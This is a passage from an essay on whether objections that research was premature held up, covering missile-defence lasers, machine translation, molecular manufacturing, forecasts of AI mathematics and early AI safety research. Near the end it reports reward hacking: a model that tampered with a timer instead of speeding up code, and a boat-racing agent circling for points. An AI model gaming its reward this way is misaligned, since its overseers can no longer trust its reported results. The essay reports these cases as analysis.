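Supporters also made a forecast. In 1987, Wood and Canavan told members of Congress that there was a reasonable chance of an effective defence within the next decade, at moderate cost. No effective defence existed ten years later. In February 2010, an iodine laser on a converted airliner destroyed a short-range ballistic missile soon after launch. The laser had roughly a megawatt of power, about 200 times as much as the iodine laser in the 1987 report. But Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had already told Congress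 that it would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to work from a useful distance, and the Pentagon later cancelled the programme.

Golden Dome, the current American plan for missile defence, includes lasers, but mainly for easier targets. They are meant to stop cruise missiles, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Officially Wants Laser Weapons For Its ‘Golden Dome’*. Laser Wars' *US Military Awards Joint Laser Weapon System Contracts* describes a 60-kilowatt laser on a Navy ship, a 300-kilowatt Army prototype and work towards a laser of more than a megawatt. In May 2026 the Pentagon's top technology official told senators that the science of laser weapons "is largely done", according to Keller (2026), *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028*. This may be true of weapons for close-range targets, but it isn't evidence that lasers can stop a nuclear attack.

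Golden Dome would use satellites to ram long-range missiles soon after launch. Scientific American cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that countering ten missiles launched almost together would take about 7,800 of these satellites. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect that about a fifth of the satellites would need replacing each year. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, write that the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about 70 years. In that time, no system has shown that it can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego oppose the project, but a single realistic test could prove them wrong.

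SDI's research did have a valuable by-product. Military scientists learned to create an artificial star by shining a laser into the upper atmosphere, measure how the air distorted its light, and reshape a telescope's mirror to compensate. The government declassified much of this work in 1991, and astronomers now use the technique on many of the largest telescopes.

Some of the physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) clearly had political reasons. Their objection was still sound, because it rested on measurements that well-informed critics could challenge. Those critics found a fivefold error in one of the main figures, but the conclusion still held.

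### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Seitz also had a part in an earlier dispute, over machine translation. In 1964, as president of the US National Academy of Sciences, he set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government on the subject. Ten years earlier, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words. Their leader predicted that useful translation might be three to five years away. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

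John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired ALPAC, a committee that assessed machine translation. Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as turning text in one language into useful text in another without any human translation or editing. By that standard, he wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". His evidence was that the Georgetown team, after eight years of work, still needed people to correct the computer's output. Correcting it took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. ALPAC published the same conclusion in *Language and Machines* (1966).

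The committee also found that the government had no shortage of human translators, which was a reason to spend less no matter how well the computers worked.

The committee's members had no obvious financial interest in ending machine translation. Some worked in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and it recommended more money for that field. One member, Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation before turning against it.

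The report had a far greater effect than its wording justified. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that it ended substantial US funding for about 20 years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. Researchers became almost ashamed to admit an interest in it. Nelson (1967) could already name only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Readers had taken "not soon" to mean "never", much as readers of *Perceptrons* took theorems about simple networks to apply to all networks.

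The "never" was wrong. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers trained a program on records of the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French. The program estimated how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. Neural networks replaced this method in the 2010s. In 2026 anyone with a phone can get the kind of translation Pierce said didn't exist, a useful machine translation of a scientific paper with no human editing, in seconds.

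ALPAC's forecast was therefore right for at least two decades, but its advice about what should come first was less successful. The committee wanted more basic research in linguistics, while the programs that eventually worked used very little linguistic theory. They needed large digital collections of translated text and computers fast enough to learn from them. Other industries built those computers anyway, so pausing the research may have done less harm than it seems. But the committee named no date or event that should prompt a reassessment, and researchers might have tried learning from examples sooner if the field had been respectable.

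The definition also left out people who were content with a rough translation. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used uncorrected output from the Georgetown system for years to decide whether a Russian paper was worth translating properly. Systran, a company that grew out of the same project, was translating Russian for the US Air Force by 1970.

### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an even more ambitious technology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Tiny machines called assemblers would build almost any stable structure piece by piece, by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. He published detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* in 1992, but nobody had built an assembler.

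Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, argued in 2001 that nobody would ever build an assembler, a machine that makes things by moving individual atoms into place. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are hollow carbon molecules. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need enough "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction site, and they wouldn't fit because the fingers are made of atoms too. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and be hard to release.

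He also pointed out that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to build 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers would be useful only in enormous numbers, so they would have to make copies of themselves.

Drexler replied that assemblers wouldn't need a finger for every atom. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, has no such fingers and still joins molecules in a precise order. This answered Smalley's first argument well. In an exchange published in December 2003, Smalley made a different argument. He said that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials, and he asked what would guide the reactions for everything else. Drexler had calculations, but no experiment that showed a general-purpose assembler at work.

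In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a widely read essay that self-copying machines might run out of control. The US government was then starting a large nanotechnology programme, mostly for materials, electronics and medicine. Drexler argued that the field's leaders dismissed assemblers to keep this fear from threatening their funding, and in 2004 the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar charge.

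There is some circumstantial evidence that Smalley's dismissal was motivated. He had campaigned for the programme and had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes. In the 2003 exchange he complained that Drexler and his supporters had "scared our children", so he evidently cared about more than the chemistry. That same week, President George W. Bush signed a nanotechnology law in which Congress had replaced a proposed study of molecular manufacturing with a narrower one on molecules that assemble themselves. But none of this shows that Smalley doubted his own argument. Drexler also had much at stake, since his reputation depended on assemblers being possible.

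In 2006, the National Research Council published the study that Congress did order. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. This was a better judgement than Smalley's because it didn't treat the lack of a demonstration as proof of impossibility.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, taking about 12 hours for each. A ribosome can join more than ten a second, several hundred thousand times as fast. As of late 2026, no laboratory appears to have built anything close to a general-purpose assembler.

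Smalley has therefore been right for 25 years that assemblers were not close, but he didn't show that they are impossible. Drexler had also proposed something more practical in a 1981 paper, which was to design new proteins as a first step towards molecular machines. In November 2003, shortly before his exchange with Smalley appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington announced a designed protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker shared a Nobel Prize for protein design in 2024. It is unclear how much Drexler influenced that work, but the first step he proposed did succeed.

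### What the sound objections share

In the best objections, critics named what was missing, measured how far away it was, and said what work should come first. The critics in the four cases did this to different degrees.

| | What was missing | How far away it was | What should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| War on Cancer | Knowledge of what makes a cell cancerous | Not measured | Basic biology |
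| Missile defence | Powerful enough beams, and ways to aim and protect them | Factors of 20 to 100,000 for different lasers | At least a decade of research before any decision to deploy |
| Machine translation | Useful output without human correction | Slower and more expensive than human translators | Linguistics, and tools to help translators |
| Molecular manufacturing | A way to control each reaction | Not measured | Experiments, according to the 2006 review |

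Only the APS panel answered all three questions in detail. Its numbers let opponents find a mistake and let later observers judge how much an advance mattered. When the airborne laser reached a megawatt, anyone could compare that with what a missile defence required. Spiegelman's comparison with Newton's laws was right and memorable, but it gave no way to tell when biologists had learned enough to start.

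The critics' advice about first steps was less reliable than their diagnosis. ALPAC was right that machine translation didn't work, but it recommended an approach that contributed little to the eventual solution. People who know why current methods fail may be no better than others at predicting which method will replace them.

These critics objected to a promised result, a schedule or a decision to build, but none of them wanted all research to stop. Spiegelman was studying cancer viruses himself, the physicists asked for years of intensive work on lasers, ALPAC recommended money for linguistics, and Smalley campaigned for nanotechnology. Their evidence was good enough to support their objections, but it would have been much too weak to justify ending the research.

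## How accurate experts have been about what is out of reach

To learn how often experts misjudge what is out of reach, we need either complete lists of problems or forecasts that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. Individual examples aren't enough, because anyone can find experts who were famously wrong and others who were right. Such lists and forecasts are scarce, but mathematics and AI both have some.

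### Hilbert's three problems

David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the early 20th century, reportedly ranked three unsolved problems in a lecture in about 1920:

- The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof.
- Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof.
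- The third problem was to prove that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental, meaning that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert thought nobody in the room would live to see that.

Hilbert had the order backwards. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof for the third problem in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. The general version was seventh on Hilbert's list of important problems, and Gelfond and Schneider solved it independently in 1934 and 1935, according to Platonic Realms' *Hilbert’s Problems*. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was not proved until November 20, 2026. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models. Alpöge posted a four-page note and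 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof.

The story about the lecture comes from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert. It depends on the memory of one listener, Carl Ludwig Siegel, who later worked on the third problem. Hilbert's 1900 address, *Mathematical Problems*, supports part of the story. He called the third problem very difficult and noted recent progress on prime numbers, but he didn't rank the problems. In another well-known story, Hilbert said that if he woke up after centuries of sleep, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests he didn't expect a proof soon.

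Even if Siegel remembered correctly, we can learn little about Hilbert's judgement from three problems, since a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six. His reported reasons are more useful. He was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had recently made progress on it, and he thought Fermat's problem needed entirely new methods. Though this is a natural way to judge difficulty, recent progress may stop short of a solution, and someone may find a new method within ten years.

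### How long conjectures stay open

A larger sample gives a better idea of how long conjectures take to resolve. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the research group AI Impacts compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. Leaving out the unresolved conjectures would have made the typical wait look too short, so the group calculated, for each age, what share of the conjectures still open at that age were then resolved.

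The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. The chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is then:

P(open after t years) = 0.5^(t/117)

By this estimate, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years and a 26% chance within 50. Someone who knew no mathematics could have predicted that each famous conjecture would stay unresolved for the next decade, and been right about 94% of the time. A long record of correctly predicting that individual problems will stay unsolved is therefore poor evidence of insight.

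On an exponential curve, a conjecture's age also doesn't affect its chance of being resolved in the next year, whether it is new or has been open for 150 years. Cotton-Barratt's model also gives a fairly steady chance of success if the total amount of work grows by a steady percentage each year, even though each extra year of work helps less as a field grows.

Bergal warns that the list includes only conjectures that people remember. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember some conjectures for being unusually hard, which would make it look too long. The data end in 2020, before AI could do this kind of work.

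### The problems resolved in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in about six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. At the rate Bergal reports, 100 conjectures would produce about 0.3 solutions in six months.

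AI was responsible for most of the change. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes figures for the top 300 problems, 95 of which were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven, and AI systems, alone or with people, resolved the other 88. Only about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

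The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. Some problems are famous because many other results depend on them. The 32 solved problems may also have been the easier ones, so we can't use the count to predict how soon the other 68 will be solved.

The share of problems solved also depends on who made the list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having AI models compare their importance in pairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 6 release included results on 90 of those 500, or 18%. But OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned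 in April of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Because OpenAI gave the total number of problems it tried, readers can at least estimate how many of its attempts failed.

None of these counts directly measures experts' accuracy, because nobody asked experts to forecast each problem. Someone who predicted in May that any given problem in the top 100 would still be open in December would have been right 68% of the time, but badly wrong to predict that AI wouldn't solve any of them. Experts can judge single problems fairly well and still miss a change that affects all of them.

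### Scored forecasts of AI progress

We can compare forecasts with outcomes more directly in AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

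| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
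| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The last forecast was the furthest off. The survey asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The typical researcher expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

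Todd attributes some of his errors to thinking in percentage points. Suppose a score doubles every six months, from 2% to 4% and so on. A forecaster who expects it to keep rising by two points every six months will predict 12% after two and a half years, but the true figure will be 64%. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

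These results are less independent than they look, because almost every question depended on how fast AI models improved. Forecasters who misjudged that trend got most of the questions wrong. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he reports his own misses, and notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

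Company leaders had more to gain from optimism than anyone else in the comparison, yet their forecasts were among the most accurate. A reader who ignored them for that reason and trusted the superforecasters, who had little at stake, would have done worse. The leaders may have had better information, since they could see unreleased models, or they may always be optimistic and happened to be right this time. We can't tell which from eighteen months of forecasts.

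### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Other predictions have been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

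Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. This seems to contradict Todd, but the ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd's rule of thumb allows an extra year. The ledger also favors bold predictions and has only five. Even if such predictions came true half the time, there would be a 19% chance that at most one in five did.

Early AI had longer delays. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported in 2012 that over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

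Fusion power is the best-known example outside AI. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. Experiments have since done so, but no fusion power station supplies electricity. But not every fusion forecast should count as a failure. A US government plan from 1976 gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, depending on the budget, and warned that with too little money practical fusion might never arrive. Congress never funded the faster schedules, so nobody tested those dates.

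| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, about 1920: the transcendence of 2 to the power of √2 | Longer than anyone present would live | About 10 years |
| Hilbert, about 1920: the Riemann hypothesis | Within his own lifetime | About 106 years |
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion | 20 years | Over 70 years for a power station |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer chess champion | 10 years | 39 years |
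| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous mathematics problem | About 30 years | Under 2 years |

These errors are well known, so they overstate how wrong a typical forecast is. They also don't support a simple correction, such as halving every expert's estimate. Working in a field doesn't reliably make people too hopeful or too cautious about it, since Bhabha was far too hopeful about his own subject and AI researchers in 2024 were far too cautious about theirs.

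### Why new tools can make waiting more attractive

By April 2026, Scientific American had published an article saying that AI was ["still nowhere near"] able to solve major open problems in mathematics. This may have been a fair description of the models its author knew, but anyone who used it as a forecast was wrong within months. Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

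A new tool can make many judgements of difficulty obsolete at once, including careful ones. Nothing in the decades of slow progress on matrix multiplication suggested that OpenAI would settle the exponent in two months. Anyone who bases an objection on an old judgement therefore has to check whether it still holds.

The same change can strengthen the argument for waiting. The mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted long ago that computers would completely change pure mathematics within a century. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that an OpenAI model has since twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the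 cost per result about 11 times higher, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Suppose a problem would take a mathematician four years, and each year there is a 30% chance that an AI system solves it first. The mathematician has a 24% chance of finishing first. At the old rate, when problems had a half-life of 117 years, the chance that nobody else would solve it first was about 98%. The 30% is invented. It is well below the recent pace for the top 100 problems, but that pace may not last if the remaining problems are harder.

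So a mathematician who wants only the answer may do better to wait. As in the wait calculation, this works only if someone else builds the tools, and AI companies are doing that anyway. The argument for waiting is much weaker where research needs more than reasoning. A computer can check a proof soon after another computer writes it, but a cancer drug still has to go through trials in patients, and engineers have to build a fusion reactor before they can test it.

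Some work also becomes more valuable as the tools improve. OpenAI's model could attempt 4,000 problems only because people had already posed them. Someone has to make sure that the computer-checkable version of a problem matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. A field without clear questions or ways to check answers may gain little from a powerful tool, so its researchers have good reason to start developing both early.

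Anyone who does wait should reconsider often, because forecasts can be wrong by decades in either direction. A funder who relied on the 2024 survey and put off all work on AI mathematics until the 2050s would have started almost three decades too late. A government that planned in 1955 to run its power stations on fusion from 1975 still could not do so today.

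## The objection that AI safety research was too early

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including future systems that may be more capable than people. Around 2015 it was a tiny field, and several leading AI researchers thought it had started decades or even centuries too soon. AI has since advanced much faster than most experts forecast, so we can now check some of each side's claims.

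### Mars and turbojets

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection in early 2015. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars: either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison a year later, though he did expect AI to take people's jobs.

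Ng made a forecast and also claimed that nobody had a method. His evidence for the forecast came from machine translation. The best systems had been trained on nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was good evidence about the programs of 2015, but it couldn't show how long better ones would take, and much better translation programs arrived within a few years.

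Ng was explaining his own choice of work, which was sensible by Hamming's rule. But his reason isn't enough to show that nobody should look for a way to attack the problem.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, relies less on how far off human-level AI is. He argues that engineers can't make something safe before anyone has designed it. In June 2023, he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a longer version, in which the year is 1920 and people who debate the question without a "semi credible design" are "discussing the sex of angels". He told TIME that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering (*Yann LeCun*).

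The history of aviation only partly supports him. In 1920 A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's aircraft research establishment in Farnborough, submitted a paper explaining why cracks spread through solids, a theory he had tested on glass. Engineers later extended the theory to metals and now use it to judge how large a crack a jet engine part can tolerate. So research from 1920 helped make turbojets safe, because parts crack in many kinds of machine. But nobody at the time could have recognized it as turbojet safety research, and most of the work on making particular engines reliable had to wait until those engines existed.

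LeCun also proposed a safety method to TIME: designers should hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it can't produce an output that violates them. He said he had thought about this for years. He evidently believes that people can do some useful work before a full design exists, at least on what kind of system to build.

*List of arguments against working on AI safety* mentions a third version of the objection, the lack of "advanced AI systems to test safety techniques on". This claim about missing instruments is the easiest of the three to check, because we only have to ask which problems researchers wanted to study and whether the systems of the time had those problems.

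### Early replies

Scott Alexander answered the objection on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2015. He was over 95% confident that people would eventually build AI far beyond human level and that our survival would then depend on its goals. He was about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore start. He thought an even chance was enough because the world had spent so little on AI risk, in total a tenth of what Floyd Mayweather had just earned from one boxing match.

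Alexander's commenters had compared early AI safety research to trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when Alan Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box. Alexander replied that the early work was meant to identify general problems, and that nobody was proposing to write code for an AI of 2075. Turing is a good example for Alexander's side. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used the kind of argument Turing had published in 1936 to prove that no program can detect every computer virus. Reasoning from before there were computers to secure thus led to a real result about security, though the result doesn't tell anyone how to protect a particular machine.

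Alexander gave three examples of general problems. A system that learns from rewards may find a way to get the reward without doing the task. A system that follows the mathematics of expected value too literally may obey anyone who makes a big enough threat, however implausible. And a system may do what people say instead of what they mean.

Alexander was right that the first problem would matter, but probably wrong about when it would appear. He wrote that "dog-level AIs" wouldn't learn to hack their own reward mechanism, and that even human-level ones might not. He feared that the problem would first show up in a superintelligent system, too late for trial and error. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that an OpenAI model, which was far from superintelligent, had been asked to make a program faster and had tampered with the timer instead. This weakens one of his reasons for starting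 early, since researchers can study a fault by experiment if weak systems already have it. Researchers also had something to test sooner than he or the objectors expected.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI, whereas nobody was moving billions of people to Mars. He also argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years to start working on it. The asteroid argument works against someone who accepts the danger and objects only that it is far off, but it doesn't address Ng's point that he saw nothing useful to do.

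Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Russell as saying that there could be reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but that he has "yet to see such an objection". His remark is about whether the risk is real, so someone could agree with him completely and still think that most of the research should wait.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected no signal for AI that would work like a fire alarm. In one experiment, 75% of students who were alone in a room reported smoke coming in, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by making it acceptable to react. He warned that people who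 wait for such a signal about AI will, in the average case, not act "until after it's essentially over" (quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017).

Yudkowsky also pointed to three papers that proposed research people could start immediately. He advised AI researchers who found them worthless to spend two timed hours trying to think of something better, and warned that some might fail because they would be more comfortable having nothing to do. That warning is a charge of motivated reasoning, but it is still useful to ask anyone who calls a problem intractable what they have tried.

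He was partly wrong about the alarm. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many experts changed their minds about how close human-level AI was, and in May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But experts still disagreed about whether it was time to worry.

### A survey of 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about common objections to AI safety. Forty-two percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

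Many of the 42% who agreed that AGI was too far off to worry about weren't rejecting safety research. In the same survey, 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so at least 25% thought AGI was too far off to worry about but didn't agree that safety work does this.

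The 42% is a rough figure. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could easily be as low as 32% or as high as 52%. They probably weren't one, because people who think a subject is not worth worrying about may not answer a survey on it. If such people were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 59%. If they were twice as likely, perhaps because they were annoyed, it would be 27%.

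Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents tended to know these ideas least. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

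Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The 15% figure is probably three people out of 20. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a worry silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

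As part of his survey, Field randomly assigned people one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. The groups were small and five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" may not matter much either, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means.

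### Charges of motive about AI risk

Critics suspect two motives behind the objection. One is to protect the field of AI. Its founders made grand promises, and funders lost patience when they failed to deliver. After a harsh review in 1973, Britain's research council slashed its support. A researcher who remembers such cuts has a reason to avoid any association with talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful. The other is profit, because companies that expect to be regulated benefit if people think the danger is remote.

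There is little direct evidence for either motive. No AI company is known to have funded a long campaign of doubt about superintelligence like the tobacco industry's campaign about smoking. Of 45 projects to build AGI in a 2017 survey, only two were dismissive of the risks. LeCun did tell TIME, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent". He has kept the same opinion since leaving, but that doesn't clear him of bias, because he still gains if people think today's language models are a dead end. He now runs AMI Labs, a start-up that is developing an alternative to them.

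Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are a better comparison. They had as much reason as he did to defend the field they helped create, but both are deeply worried about AI. In the same interview, LeCun says he and Hinton differ because Hinton thinks language models are smarter and closer to human-level AI than he does. That is a disagreement about evidence, and it would exist even if neither man had a stake in the answer.

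Field's figures allow a crude test of whether profit motivates the objection. If it does, people in industry should raise the objection more often than academics. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
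| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to say that AGI was too far away or that safety work wastes time. Only about 14 respondents came from industry, so none of these differences means much. The safety researchers clearly differ from the others on the first two statements, although, judging by the averages, only seven of them answered. We can't infer motives from that gap either, because people choose to work on problems they think are urgent, and working on a problem also gives them reasons to call it urgent.

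Charges against the people who warn about AI are just as common. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, December 2025) argues that the loudest warnings come from those building the systems, because a story about godlike AI justifies huge investments and makes the companies look indispensable. It adds that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good through careful reasoning, have paid for much of the research and so shaped what people study. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes the narrower charge that the AI company Anthropic gains free publicity for its public offering when people believe its models are close to superintelligence. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun thinks many people in AI safety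 have "an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism.

O'Sullivan and Kaplan say that frightening talk helps AI companies, while LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Perhaps it helps one company but harms the industry. Until someone measures the effect, a reader can't tell whether a chief executive's warning is a sales pitch or a statement against the company's interest. It is easier to see that safety researchers have an interest in being believed.

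None of this has much to do with whether anyone could do useful work in 2015. Despite his suspicion, O'Sullivan concedes that the early theorists helped later work on policy and safety by clarifying questions about control and long-term risk.

### What the early research produced

One of the three papers Yudkowsky cited was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They described five problems that existing methods could run into, using a cleaning robot as an example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, for instance, it might close its eyes. This is reward misspecification, which means rewarding a system for something other than what its designers want.

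That December, OpenAI published a real case from a boat-racing video game. Its program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to avoid writing down a reward at all. They showed a person two short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted the person's choices:

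P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

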